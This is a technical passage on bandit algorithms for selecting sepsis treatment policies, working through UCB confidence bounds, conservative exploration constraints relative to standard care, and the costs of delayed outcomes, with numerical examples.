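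Suppose 80% of patients survive under standard care, 82% under candidate A, 79% under B and 70% under C. A hospital that divides 1,000 patients equally among the four should expect 42.5 more deaths than if it had treated everyone under A, so its regret is 42.5. Giving everyone standard care has a regret of 20, which grows by 20 with every further thousand patients because the hospital never discovers that A is better. But the equal split also leads to 22.5 more expected deaths than standard care. A conservative constraint limits this excess over standard care, which regret doesn't measure.

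A good learner's regret grows much more slowly than the number of patients. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* gives a method whose regret stops growing, but the learner must know the value of the best arm and a lower limit on the smallest gap in advance, and a hospital with untested policies knows neither.

### From Hoeffding's inequality to the UCB rule

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to stray from the true value. If $s$ patients receive the same policy, their outcomes are independent, and a share $\hat\mu$ of them survive, then for any margin $\varepsilon$

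$$P(\mu\ge\hat\mu+\varepsilon)\le e^{-2s\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable error probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the confidence radius:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2s}}$$

With 100 patients and an error probability of 5%, the radius is 12 percentage points. If 80 of the 100 survive, the upper confidence bound is 92%.

A bandit learner computes these bounds again for every patient, and an error probability of 5% each time would soon add up to many errors. The standard algorithm, UCB1, therefore uses $\delta=t^{-4}$ for patient $t$, so the permitted error shrinks quickly. Substituting this into the radius gives the rule. After trying each policy once, the learner gives patient $t$ the policy with the highest value of

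$$\hat\mu_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{s_i}}$$

where $s_i$ is the number of earlier patients who received policy $i$. *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies* (2011) describes the same procedure. A policy can have a high bound because its patients did well or because it has had few patients. The second term makes the learner return to policies it has neglected.

Suppose the learner has treated ten patients under each of four policies. Eight survived under standard care, nine under A, seven under B and six under C. The table covers the next five patients and shows the upper bounds, in percent, just before each choice.

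| Patient | Standard care | A | B | C | Choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 166.2 | 176.2 | 156.2 | 146.2 | A | died |
| 42 | 166.5 | 164.3 | 156.5 | 146.5 | standard care | died |
| 43 | 155.4 | 164.5 | 156.7 | 146.7 | A | survived |
| 44 | 155.7 | 162.7 | 157.0 | 147.0 | A | died |
| 45 | 155.9 | 153.5 | 157.3 | 147.3 | B | not yet known |

Patient 45 receives B even though only 70% of B's patients have survived, compared with 73% under standard care and 77% under A. But B has had fewer patients than either.

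All the bounds exceed 100%, the highest possible survival rate. With ten patients per policy, the radius is about 86 points, so the bounds rank the policies but give a doctor no information about survival. Even at patient 10,000, a policy with 80% survival would need to have been used on about 460 patients before its bound fell below 100%. The example also assumes that the hospital knows each outcome before the next patient arrives. If the outcome is death within 90 days, a busy hospital would have to choose policies for many patients using counts that lack recent outcomes.

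### How often the learner tries a poor policy

Suppose that at patient $t$ every true survival rate lies within one radius of its observed average. The best policy's upper bound is then at least $\mu^*$. A worse policy's observed average is at most one radius above its true value, so its upper bound is at most $\mu_i$ plus two radii. The learner can choose the worse policy only if its bound is at least as high as that of the best policy, which requires

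$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{s_i}}\ge\Delta_i,\qquad\text{or}\qquad s_i\le\frac{8\ln t}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

Once a poor policy has been tried on more patients than this, the learner can choose it again only if one of the bounds is wrong. Those errors add only a small constant to the average number of tries. *A Finite-Time Analysis of Multi-armed Bandits Problems with Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2011) gives the full guarantee: over $n$ patients, the learner tries the policy at most $8\ln(n)/\Delta_i^2+1+\pi^2/3$ times on average, where the last two terms add up to about 4.3.

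The limit on tries grows with the logarithm of the number of patients, so going from 10,000 patients to 100 million only doubles it. The limit is also inversely proportional to the squared gap, so halving the gap quadruples it.

### Two points of survival and 10,000 patients

Candidate A's two-percentage-point advantage over standard care would be a major medical advance, since it would save one in ten of the patients who now die. With that gap of 0.02 and 10,000 patients, the main term of UCB1's upper bound on tries of the worse policy is 8 × 9.21 / 0.0004, or about 184,000.

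With only 10,000 patients, this limit does not rule out giving standard care to everyone, because it falls below the number of patients only after about 248,000 of them. UCB1 would usually do better than the limit guarantees. It keeps the upper bounds of the two policies nearly equal, so, ignoring chance variation, it would give about 3,450 patients standard care and 6,550 policy A. The expected regret is then 69 lives, compared with 100 for an equal split and 200 for standard care alone.

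Better algorithms and proofs also lower the ceiling. Hoeffding's inequality makes no use of the fact that survival at 80% varies less than a coin toss. UCB-V measures the variance of the outcomes. KL-UCB replaces the radius with a bound designed for outcomes that have only two values. Its upper bound is the largest survival rate $q$ for which $s\cdot\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu,q)\le\ln t$, where

$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

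measures how poorly a true rate of $q$ would explain an observed rate of $p$. For standard care at patient 41, with eight survivors out of ten, this gives 98.6% instead of 166.2%. *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) shows that ordinary UCB is the same rule with a cruder measure of distance, and that KL-UCB always has the smaller regret guarantee.

| Method | Main term of the limit on tries | Gap of 2 points, 10,000 patients |
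|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | $8\ln n/\Delta^2$ | 184,000 |
| UCB-V | $10(\sigma^2/\Delta^2+2/\Delta)\ln n$ | 46,000 |
| UCB with a narrower radius | $\ln n/(2\Delta^2)$ | 11,500 |
| KL-UCB | $\ln n/\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i,\mu^*)$ | 7,000 |

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one outcome, which is 0.16 at 80% survival. The third row follows from a refined proof described in the survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012). The last two rows are approximations for large numbers of patients. According to *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (Garivier and Cappé, 2011), the final row matches the lower bound of Lai and Robbins for outcomes such as survival. This means that an algorithm that performs well at all survival rates cannot, in the long run, try the worse policy much less often than the final row indicates.

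A conventional trial has a similar problem, because it needs about 6,000 patients per arm to detect a fall in mortality from 20% to 18% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. That is 12,000 patients for two policies and 24,000 for four. The CLASSIC and CLOVERS trials each enrolled fewer than 1,600. A trial that split 10,000 patients equally between two arms would have about 72% power to detect the same fall.

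The trial's 6,000 and KL-UCB's 7,000 are close because both are roughly $2\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ times a constant. The constant is 7.8 for the trial, based on its significance level and power, and $\ln 10{,}000$, or 9.2, for the bandit. Both designs need thousands of patients because the gap is small, whereas the figure of 184,000 mostly reflects a loose method. A trial aims to produce a comparison that others can check, while a bandit aims to lose few patients along the way. The bandit's uneven groups make the final comparison less precise, and its observed averages can be biased because the learner stops using a policy after a run of bad luck.

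Large differences are much easier to detect. For candidate C, which is 12 points worse than A, the KL-UCB term is only about 220 patients, and a trial would need about 200 per arm. A bandit over whole policies is therefore better suited to discarding a clearly harmful candidate than to choosing between two good ones. But each of those 220 patients would have had a 12-point lower chance of survival than under A, and the UCB rule does not prevent the learner from assigning them to C early and in quick succession.

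### Using old records and the similarity between policies

UCB1 begins with no information and learns about each policy separately. A-OPS, the method Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues present in *Active Offline Policy Selection* (2021), starts from off-policy estimates and uses each new outcome to update the estimates for similar policies too.

It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats the unknown values of all the policies as draws from one joint normal distribution. The kernel states how strongly the values of two policies should correlate:

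$$K(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\sigma_k^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\bar d(\pi_1,\pi_2)}{\ell}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ sets how much values vary between policies, $\bar d$ is the average distance between the two policies' actions over states from the old records, and $\ell$ controls how quickly the correlation fades as $\bar d$ grows. With discrete actions, such as the 25 dose combinations in sepsis, $\bar d$ is the share of states in which the two policies choose differently. If $\ell$ is 0.2, the correlation is 0.61 for policies that disagree in 10% of states and 0.02 for policies that disagree in 80%. A death under one policy therefore lowers the estimate for a policy that disagrees with it in 10% of states, but hardly affects the estimate for one that disagrees in 80%.

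The model treats the off-policy estimate and each patient's outcome as noisy measurements of a policy's value, and weights each by its precision. A single survival outcome, scored 0 or 100, has a standard deviation of about 40 points, so an off-policy estimate with a standard error of 10 points would count as much as 16 patients. The learner next tries the policy with the highest upper confidence bound, $m_k+\sqrt{\beta\,\Sigma_{kk}}$, where $m_k$ is the current estimate for policy $k$, $\Sigma_{kk}$ is its variance, and $\beta$ sets the amount of exploration.

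Konyushkova and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated movement tasks, four simulated robot-arm tasks and three Atari games, choosing among 50 to 200 candidate policies each time. They measured simple regret, which is the gap between the best policy and the one the learner finally recommends. A-OPS soon overtook both the choice based on off-policy estimates alone and a method that tried all policies equally often. On the robot-arm tasks, it more than halved the regret of the off-policy choice in under 100 episodes. The same algorithm without the off-policy estimates had not caught up with that choice by then.

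Sharing information between policies improved the results in 11 of 12 comparisons. It also made the number of candidates matter less. Increasing the number from 25 to 200 barely affected A-OPS, because the added policies resembled the existing ones, but greatly weakened the method that tried all policies equally. In experiments with a real robot that stacked objects, each with 20 candidates, A-OPS needed fewer than 200 trials to recommend a better policy than fitted Q evaluation did.

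These savings would be valuable in sepsis, but they depend on assumptions that hold less well there. The model treats errors in the off-policy estimates as random, with no tendency to be too high or too low. Confounding, however, can push the estimates for all the candidates upward together. The value of standard care comes directly from recorded outcomes, so this shared bias would make every candidate look better than standard care. If the model also treated the estimates as precise, to within one percentage point for example, each would count as much as the outcomes of 1,600 patients, and many patients would die before new outcomes corrected the bias. Konyushkova and colleagues found that starting the search without off-policy estimates could work better than starting with those from some poor estimators.

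The kernel also assumes that policies with similar actions have similar results. Two sepsis policies could agree in 99% of states and differ only in that one gives more fluid to patients who are already overloaded. With $\ell = 0.2$, the model would assign them a correlation of 0.95.

Simple regret also excludes losses during the search. That is reasonable for a robot in a laboratory, where a failed attempt wastes some time. Konyushkova and colleagues assume that safety controls in the hardware will stop a dangerous policy, which then earns a low reward and becomes less likely to be tried again. No such hardware protects a patient, so a hospital would also need to limit which policies the learner may try.

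### Choosing a policy for each patient

No single policy may be the best for all patients. Suppose a candidate lowers mortality from 20% to 12% in half of all patients and raises it from 20% to 24% in the other half. On average it lowers mortality by two points, and a trial would need about 6,000 patients per arm to detect that. If doctors could tell the two groups apart on admission, a trial would need only about 330 patients per arm in the first group and 1,700 in the second. It would also show that half of the patients should not receive the policy. If the policy's effect did not differ between the chosen groups, dividing the patients would only leave fewer for each comparison.

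First-glance off-policy selection (FPS), from Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design*, looks for such groups in old records. It divides past patients by their first recorded state, searching for the division that gives the largest estimated improvement over the treatment they received. For each group $m$ and candidate $\pi$ it estimates that improvement as

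$$\hat D_m^\pi=\frac{1}{|I_m|}\sum_{i\in I_m}(\rho_i G_i-G_i)$$

where $I_m$ is the set of patients in the group, $G_i$ is a patient's outcome, and $\rho_i$ is the same product of probability ratios as in weighted importance sampling. A new patient receives the policy with the highest estimate in her group. FPS does no exploration, so it can reduce the number of patients a later trial needs but can't replace the trial.

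Gao and colleagues tested FPS on a sepsis simulator with as many states and treatment combinations as the one Tang and Wiens used. Of the three candidate policies, one withheld antibiotics on admission, one always gave them, and one was trained by policy iteration. Some simulated patients had unrecorded illnesses that made antibiotics less effective. Each cell below gives the error of the value estimate, the average return from following the policy the method chose, and the regret of that choice, averaged over ten runs.

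| Method | 2,500 past patients | 5,000 past patients | 10,000 past patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPS | 0.026 / 0.132 / 0.042 | 0.006 / 0.149 / 0.020 | 0.022 / 0.130 / 0.016 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.054 / 0.121 / 0.066 | 0.046 / 0.123 / 0.050 | 0.022 / 0.129 / 0.019 |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 0.109 / 0.121 / 0.066 | 0.082 / 0.123 / 0.050 | 0.097 / 0.121 / 0.029 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.070 / 0.129 / 0.106 | 0.073 / 0.121 / 0.208 | 0.105 / 0.121 / 0.029 |
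| Weighted doubly robust | 8.281 / 0.121 / 0.066 | 3.443 / 0.123 / 0.050 | 0.995 / 0.121 / 0.029 |
| MAGIC (a blend of estimators) | 5.681 / 0.129 / 0.106 | 3.238 / 0.123 / 0.050 | 1.210 / 0.121 / 0.029 |

FPS has the lowest regret at every sample size, but its average return is clearly higher only with 5,000 past patients. With 2,500, it beats fitted Q evaluation by 0.003, and its own result has a standard error of 0.02. With 10,000, weighted importance sampling is almost as good. The task is also fairly easy, since two of the three candidates usually have similar values and the third withholds antibiotics from patients with an infection. Fitted Q evaluation ranked policies best in Tang and Wiens's test but has the highest regret here with 5,000 patients, which is another reason not to rely on a single estimator when making a shortlist.

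Gao and colleagues also tested FPS on students in a university probability course. They trained it on data from five semesters and used it to choose among four teaching policies in a sixth. The clearest gains came in two groups of struggling students, with only 12 and 6 members. In the two larger groups, the confidence intervals for the gain included zero. The result supports choosing policies by group, but it provides little evidence about whether FPS could find reliable groups among patients with sepsis.

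### Bandits that choose among prediction models

*OnAI-Comp* (2022) applied bandits to sepsis, but the arms were machine learning models for early detection, not treatment policies. On retrospective data, the learner's average regret fell until its choices converged on the best strategy.

*Sepsyn-OLCP* (Zhou, Beyah and colleagues, 2025) calls such models "AI clinicians", although the models recommend no treatment. Its system estimates an upper and a lower bound on each model's performance for the current patient. It compares a leading model with its strongest rival and selects the one with the wider gap between its bounds, because it should learn more from that choice. Zhou and colleagues trained the system on the records of 2,000 patients and tested it on 500, half of whom developed sepsis.

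AUROC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. A neural network alone had an AUROC of 0.65, and the best single model, XGBoost, had 0.72. The best mixture reached 0.74, a small gain over XGBoost, and it was the best of many combinations of models and settings tried on the same 500 patients. Some mixtures did worse than XGBoost alone. The F-measure, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases detected, never rose much above 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random forest alone had 89% accuracy but an F-measure of zero, because it correctly flagged no sepsis cases.

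*Multi Armed Bandit Based Adaptive Model Selection for Clinical AI Governance*, a 2026 preprint, used an action elimination rule to choose among models that predict death in intensive care. The rule discards a model once the data show with enough confidence that it is worse than another. In a simulation that replayed 3,000 admissions with realistic delays before outcomes were known, this method had lower regret than a single fixed model, random choice or an average of the models. It also missed fewer high-risk patients, with similar overall accuracy.

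In a related preprint, *Adaptive FHIR Native AI Governance for Clinical Decision Support*, an adaptive learner lowered a safety-weighted cost from 129 to 120 in a simulation of 2,272 decisions on synthetic records. Even so, according to the preprint, methods that explore are not ready for clinical use without further safety constraints.

Choosing among sepsis prediction models is easier than choosing among treatment policies because a hospital can test a model without affecting the patient's care. It can run six models in the background, wait to see who develops sepsis, and score all six on every patient, so it doesn't have to explore to learn which is best. It can also score them on old records without importance weights. When it treats a patient under one policy, however, it never sees what would have happened under the others. Prediction models lose some of this advantage once doctors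 act on the predictions, because an early alarm may lead to treatment that prevents the predicted sepsis.

Choosing among sepsis predictors is also safer than choosing among treatments. A doctor can examine the patient before acting on a false alarm, and may still notice a case that the model missed. A dose acts on the body directly, and the doctor may be unable to reverse it. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that more immediate and less reversible actions should require more evidence. By that standard, success in choosing among sepsis predictors is weak evidence that the same algorithms could safely choose fluids and vasopressors.

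## Limiting the total loss relative to standard care

Because the UCB rule can give a poor policy to many early patients, Wu and colleagues add a check before each choice. The learner may follow the UCB rule only if a pessimistic estimate of its total reward stays close enough to what standard care would have achieved.

### The constraint and the budget

Let $\mu_0$ be the probability of survival under standard care and $I_s$ the policy that patient $s$ receives. The conservative constraint is

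$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\qquad\text{for every } t.$$

The constraint sums survival probabilities rather than observed outcomes, so an unlucky run of deaths does not violate it. The left side minus the right side is the budget, $Z_t$. Each patient on standard care adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the budget. Each patient on policy $i$ changes it by $\mu_i-(1-\alpha)\mu_0$, which is a loss if $\mu_i<(1-\alpha)\mu_0$.

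The learner cannot compute the budget, because it does not know the candidates' survival rates. The algorithm, conservative UCB, therefore uses lower confidence bounds. For each patient it finds the policy $J$ with the highest upper bound and computes

$$\xi_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\lambda_{I_s}+\lambda_J-(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the current lower bound for policy $i$, and $\lambda_0=\mu_0$ if the hospital knows the survival rate under standard care. This is the lowest plausible budget after giving the next patient policy $J$. If it is zero or more, the patient receives $J$. Otherwise she receives standard care. All the confidence bounds hold together, at all times, with probability at least $1-\delta$, and whenever they hold the constraint holds too.

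### Forty-nine patients on standard care

Suppose that 80% of patients survive under standard care and $\alpha$ is 0.02. The learner must then keep average expected survival at 78.4% or higher, and each patient on standard care adds 0.016 to the budget.

If the hospital knows nothing about a candidate, the candidate's lower bound is zero, and using it once takes 0.784 from the budget. Since 0.784 / 0.016 = 49, the learner may first try the candidate on patient 50. If the hospital has a trustworthy lower bound of 0.70, one use takes at most 0.084. Since 0.084 / 0.016 = 5.25, six patients on standard care are enough.

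If the untested candidate is certain to kill patient 50, the expected number of survivors among the first 50 patients is 49 × 0.80 = 39.2. The constraint requires at least 50 × 0.784 = 39.2, so it still holds. Because it limits only the total loss across patients, it allows patient 50's chance of survival to fall from 80% to zero.

The number 49 is $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, so it does not depend on how many patients survive under standard care. The learner would wait for 19 patients if $\alpha$ were 0.05, and for 99 if it were 0.01.

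After the first trial, the lower bound rises slowly. The table assumes three candidates, $\delta=0.05$, and a confidence radius of $\sqrt{\ln(60s^3)/(2s)}$ after $s$ patients. This radius adapts the simple radius of Wu and colleagues to outcomes that can only be survival or death. Only one candidate is in use, and 80% of its patients survive, the same as under standard care. The last column gives the number of patients who must have received standard care to cover the shortfall.

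| Patients on the candidate | Survivors | Survivors the test counts | Patients needed on standard care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.6 | 454 |
| 50 | 40 | 20.1 | 1,194 |
| 200 | 160 | 115.3 | 2,595 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 688.6 | 5,963 |

This candidate causes no more deaths than standard care. In the last row, the learner must still assign about six patients to standard care for each one it assigns to the candidate, because the data do not yet rule out that the candidate is worse.

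### What caution costs

A simpler method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, gives everyone standard care until the budget covers the largest loss that UCB might later cause, and then runs UCB without checks. If UCB's guarantee allowed a loss of 100 lives, the waiting period would be 100 / 0.016 = 6,250 patients. In the worst case, the waiting period multiplies the regret by a factor of order $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$.

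Conservative UCB adds a term to the regret instead. With $K$ candidates and $n$ patients, its regret is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, of order

$$\sqrt{nKL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ grows with the logarithm of $n$. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB. The second is the cost of keeping patients on standard care when a better candidate exists, and halving $\alpha$ doubles it. A more detailed version of the second term is

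$$\frac{6L\,\Delta_0}{\alpha\mu_0}\left(\frac{1}{g_1}+\dots+\frac{1}{g_K}\right),$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the gap between standard care and the best policy, and $g_i$ is either $\Delta_i$ or $\Delta_0-\Delta_i$, whichever is larger. This term is small if standard care is nearly the best policy and the candidates are clearly worse. The learner then discards them quickly, and its patients lose little by staying on standard care in the meantime.

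Some such cost is unavoidable. Wu and colleagues prove that any learner that meets the constraint on average will, for some set of survival rates, have a regret of at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{K}{51.5\,\alpha\mu_0},\ \sqrt{\frac{Kn}{51.5}}\right\}.$$

The proof assumes normally distributed outcomes with a variance of 1. It uses the constraint only after the last patient, so dropping the earlier checks cannot improve the worst case. Dropping them can still help in practice. In the paper's simulations, a method that met the constraint only at the end could explore early and had lower regret.

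The upper and lower bounds differ by only a logarithmic factor in $n$, but their constants differ greatly. With 10,000 patients and the three candidates from the previous section, whose survival rates are 82%, 79% and 70%, the added term in the upper bound is about 10,900 lives, even with $L$ reduced to suit survival outcomes. The lower bound is about 24, and giving everyone standard care would lose 200. For a study of this size, the theory guarantees that the constraint holds but not that the learner will do better than standard care.

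### A less cautious test

*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) compared conservative UCB with an ideal version that used the true average rewards to check the constraint. In simulation, the ideal version had almost the same regret as ordinary UCB, so most of conservative UCB's extra regret came from loose lower bounds rather than the constraint itself.

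Their test counts the outcomes that past patients actually had. If $m$ patients have received a candidate, the test adds up their survivors and subtracts a single margin for luck,

$$\sigma\sqrt{2mL}+\tfrac{2}{3}L,\qquad L=\ln(3m^2/\delta),$$

where $\sigma$ is 1/2 for survival. It uses a lower confidence bound only for the next patient. Suppose each of three candidates has had 50 patients, of whom 40 survived. The older test counts 20.1 survivors for each candidate, or 60 in all. The new one counts 120 − 42 = 78, because chance errors in the three groups partly cancel. With a single candidate the order reverses, and the older test counts 20.1 while the new one counts 14.8. Garcelon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove their test is always the less cautious one.

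They also have the learner look for other candidates that pass the test when the UCB choice fails it. The learner returns to standard care only if none of those candidates has an upper bound above standard care's value. In the least favourable of 70 simulated problems, with ten options and a million rounds, the two changes together cut regret by 51%. The new way of counting past outcomes cut it by 43% by itself.

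A third proposal requires the constraint to hold only at regular checkpoints, which would suit a safety board that reviews the results every 500 patients. The learner may then explore first and make up any shortfall in the budget before the checkpoint. In the running example, it could treat the first ten patients with an unknown candidate, because the next 490 patients, on standard care, would add 490 × 0.016 = 7.84 to the budget, exactly the amount the ten might use up. Spacing the checkpoints further apart lowers regret but puts more of the possible harm on the first patients.

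### Patients with different risks

Survival under standard care varies from patient to patient. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm, CLUCB, that allows for this. CLUCB describes each pairing of a patient with a treatment by $d$ numerical features and assumes that the expected outcome is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown, but the outcome of each exploratory treatment narrows the set of plausible weights. For each new patient, CLUCB finds the treatment with the best expected outcome under the most favourable plausible weights. It selects that treatment only if the total outcome would still meet the constraint under the least favourable plausible weights. Otherwise, it uses the baseline treatment.

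The added loss from caution no longer grows with the number of patients, an improvement on the bound of Wu and colleagues, where it grows logarithmically, but it can still be very large. With ten features, $\alpha$ times baseline survival at 0.016, $\delta$ at 0.05 and the constants for noise and scale set to 1, the proof allows billions of patients to receive standard care before caution ends.

Simulations are more encouraging. With 100 options and four features, CLUCB never broke the constraint in the first 1,000 rounds, while the unconstrained algorithm broke it in many of those rounds, especially when $\alpha$ was small. On a dataset of joke ratings, Garcelon and colleagues' test cut CLUCB's regret by more than half.

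A shared budget is troubling in medicine because experiments on the sickest patients use the least of it. Suppose 95% of mildly ill patients and 60% of severely ill ones survive under standard care. Each mildly ill patient on standard care adds 0.019 to the budget. Trying an unknown policy takes 0.931 from it if the patient is mildly ill but only 0.588 if she is severely ill, because severely ill patients are less likely to survive under standard care. An experiment on a severely ill patient therefore requires the budget from 31 mildly ill patients on standard care, while an experiment on another mildly ill patient requires 49. Nothing in the constraint prevents exploration from concentrating on the sickest patients. A hospital could avoid this by keeping a separate budget for each risk group, but each budget would then grow more slowly.

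CLUCB also needs the features before it chooses. *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2022) covers learners that have only a probability distribution over the features, as happens in a hospital when treatment has to start before the blood results are back.

### Choosing doses during a stay

A learner that chooses doses step by step needs a constraint for Markov decision processes. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, by Garcelon and the same co-authors, explains why such a constraint is harder to define. An action that looks harmless when taken can lead to a state where even the baseline policy does badly, and returning to the baseline may then not restore the budget.

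Separate episodes remove part of the difficulty, because a new patient does not start in the state where the last one ended. The constraint can then compare the values of whole policies:

$$\sum_{l=1}^{k}V_1^{\pi_l}(s_l)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\sum_{l=1}^{k}V_1^{\pi_b}(s_l),$$

where $s_l$ is the state of patient $l$ on admission, $\pi_l$ the policy she receives and $\pi_b$ the baseline. The value covers the entire stay, so it includes the later consequences of an early dose.

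The algorithm for this case, CUCBVI, picks an optimistic policy for each patient and then works back from the last step to find a lower bound on its value:

$$\underline v_h(s)=\sum_a \pi_h(a\mid s)\Big[\hat r(s,a)-b(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\,\underline v_{h+1}(s')\Big].$$

Here $\hat r$ and $\hat p$ are the estimated reward and transition probabilities, and $b$ is a margin of error that is large for actions the learner has rarely taken in that state. If the total computed with this lower bound meets the constraint, the patient receives the new policy for her whole stay. Otherwise she receives the baseline.

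With 200 states and 25 actions, most of the 5,000 margins would stay large for a long time. Survival cannot be negative, so a hospital could raise any negative lower bound to zero. Even then, the learner can explore on only one patient in 50 when $\alpha$ is 0.02. The published version of CUCBVI stores data only from episodes in which it explored, so it also learns nothing from the other 49 patients. A hospital should store their data too, as the same paper's algorithm for continuous processes does.

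In theory, the number of episodes that use the baseline grows only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. But with 20 steps per stay and survival of 80% under standard care and 82% under the best policy, the bound on the added regret exceeds $10^{17}$ lives. The bound helps show how the added regret depends on $\alpha$ and the number of states, but it is not useful for planning a study. Simulations, including those that compare CUCBVI with later methods, are a better guide to how CUCBVI behaves.

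### Stricter limits

*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) criticizes all these constraints for allowing a loss that grows in proportion to the number of patients. In the running example, the allowance is 160 expected deaths beyond standard care in 10,000 patients, and 1,600 in 100,000. A learner that has found a better policy will not use the allowance, but the constraint alone would not prevent it from doing so.

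A stage-wise constraint applies the limit to every round separately. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) requires the expected reward in each round to be at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's. Unused loss allowance from earlier rounds doesn't carry over, so a candidate with a lower bound of zero could never pass, however many patients had received standard care. The paper's algorithm starts learning by making small random changes to the baseline action. With $\alpha = 0.02$ and plausible values for the other constants, the random part has a weight of under 1%.

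Small changes make sense for a dose, which a doctor can raise slightly, but a shortlist of whole policies has no intermediate options. The learner could only mix policies by assigning them at random. If each patient had a 2% chance of receiving an unknown policy, her expected survival before the assignment would be at least 0.98 × 0.80 = 78.4%, which meets the stage-wise limit even if the policy is always fatal. But a patient assigned to the unknown policy would be no better protected than patient 50 in the earlier example.

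Afsharrad and colleagues' algorithm also lets several learners pool their data, as a group of hospitals might. The constraint then applies to the average across the group, so outcomes at one hospital could fall below the limit. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) includes a version that maximises one outcome while limiting losses in another. A hospital could use it to improve survival without giving up much kidney function. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the stage-wise limit to several related tasks.

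Another approach keeps the allowance from growing in proportion to the number of patients. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents an algorithm called DUET whose expected loss relative to the baseline grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In each round, DUET draws the action from either the baseline or a learner. It doubles the learner's weight when the learner's estimated advantage over the baseline is large enough, so that past gains cover the risk of the next phase. If the learner loses more to the baseline than the allowance permits, DUET doubles the allowance and restarts with a smaller weight on the learner.

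DUET would be hard to use in a hospital. It gives the baseline and the learner equal weight at the start, so the learner would choose the policy for about half of the first patients. Its guarantee covers the expected loss at any fixed time, while the constraint of Wu and colleagues holds with high probability at all times simultaneously. DUET also requires a baseline that already uses every arm with some positive probability, and standard care never uses an untested policy. A hospital could define its baseline as standard care with a 1% chance of each candidate, but the comparison would then ignore any harm from using the candidates that often.

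The coverage requirement is weaker for actions made up of several parts, since the baseline must use every part but not every combination. Fluid and vasopressor levels don't fit this setting, because DUET requires a separate observed loss for each part, and a hospital observes only whether the patient survived the combined treatment.

Standard care also provides no direct information about the candidates. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) avoids this problem in systems that ask people which of two options they prefer. When the budget runs out, the algorithm shows the baseline next to the alternative expected to be most informative. The constraint counts only the better of the two, so any pair that includes the baseline satisfies it. This might suit a screen on which doctors compare two proposed treatment plans, but it does not apply to the treatment itself,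 because a patient receives only one plan.

### Outcomes that arrive weeks later

Like UCB1, conservative UCB needs each outcome before the next patient arrives. If a group of hospitals admits 100 patients with sepsis a week and measures survival at 90 days, about 1,290 patients have unknown outcomes at any time. Even if only one patient in 50 is exploratory, about 26 of them would be treated under a candidate policy. Doctors would notice if all 26 died in the first week, but not if the policy lowered survival from 80% to 70%.

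The constraint can still be enforced when outcomes are delayed. Because it concerns expected survival, the learner can count each patient whose outcome is pending at the current lower confidence bound on survival under her policy, computed from completed cases. Those cases must be a fair sample, however. A death is known on the day it happens but survival only on day 90, so the outcomes known at any moment include too many deaths. That would make candidate policies look worse than they are. It would also make standard care look worse, which lowers the limit if the hospital estimates the baseline from the same data. Using only patients admitted at least 90 days ago, including those who died early, avoids this bias and preserves the guarantee, though it delays learning.

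Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) treat delay more generally in *Prudent-Banker*. They call the losses that the learner has caused but not yet observed a "hidden debt". Like DUET, their algorithm mixes a learner with the baseline and increases the learner's weight when the evidence favours it. To allow for the debt, it requires extra evidence, which grows with the square root of the total delay $D$, the sum of all the waiting times in rounds. Because $D$ is unknown in advance, the algorithm starts with a low estimate and restarts with a higher one whenever the delays exceed it. The expected loss relative to the baseline then grows only with $\log D$.

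In a simulation with 50,000 rounds, 100 options and random delays, the loss relative to the baseline stayed bounded. For the hospitals above, the algorithm would be safe but might learn almost nothing. Over 10,000 patients, $D$ would be about 12.9 million. If the baseline used each option at least 1% of the time, the extra evidence needed would amount to a gap of about a million lives, but the true gap between two policies cannot exceed 10,000. A faster outcome, such as survival to day seven, would shorten the delay, but a policy could improve survival to day seven without improving survival to day 90.

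### A baseline that is uncertain or changes

The test needs the survival rate under standard care, and an estimate from old records may be out of date. Suppose the records give 80%, but care has improved and the true rate is 83%. The learner would use a limit of 78.4% instead of the correct 81.3%, so it would accept a candidate with a known survival rate of 79%. Over 10,000 patients, that candidate would cause 400 more deaths than standard care, when the constraint was meant to allow at most 166.

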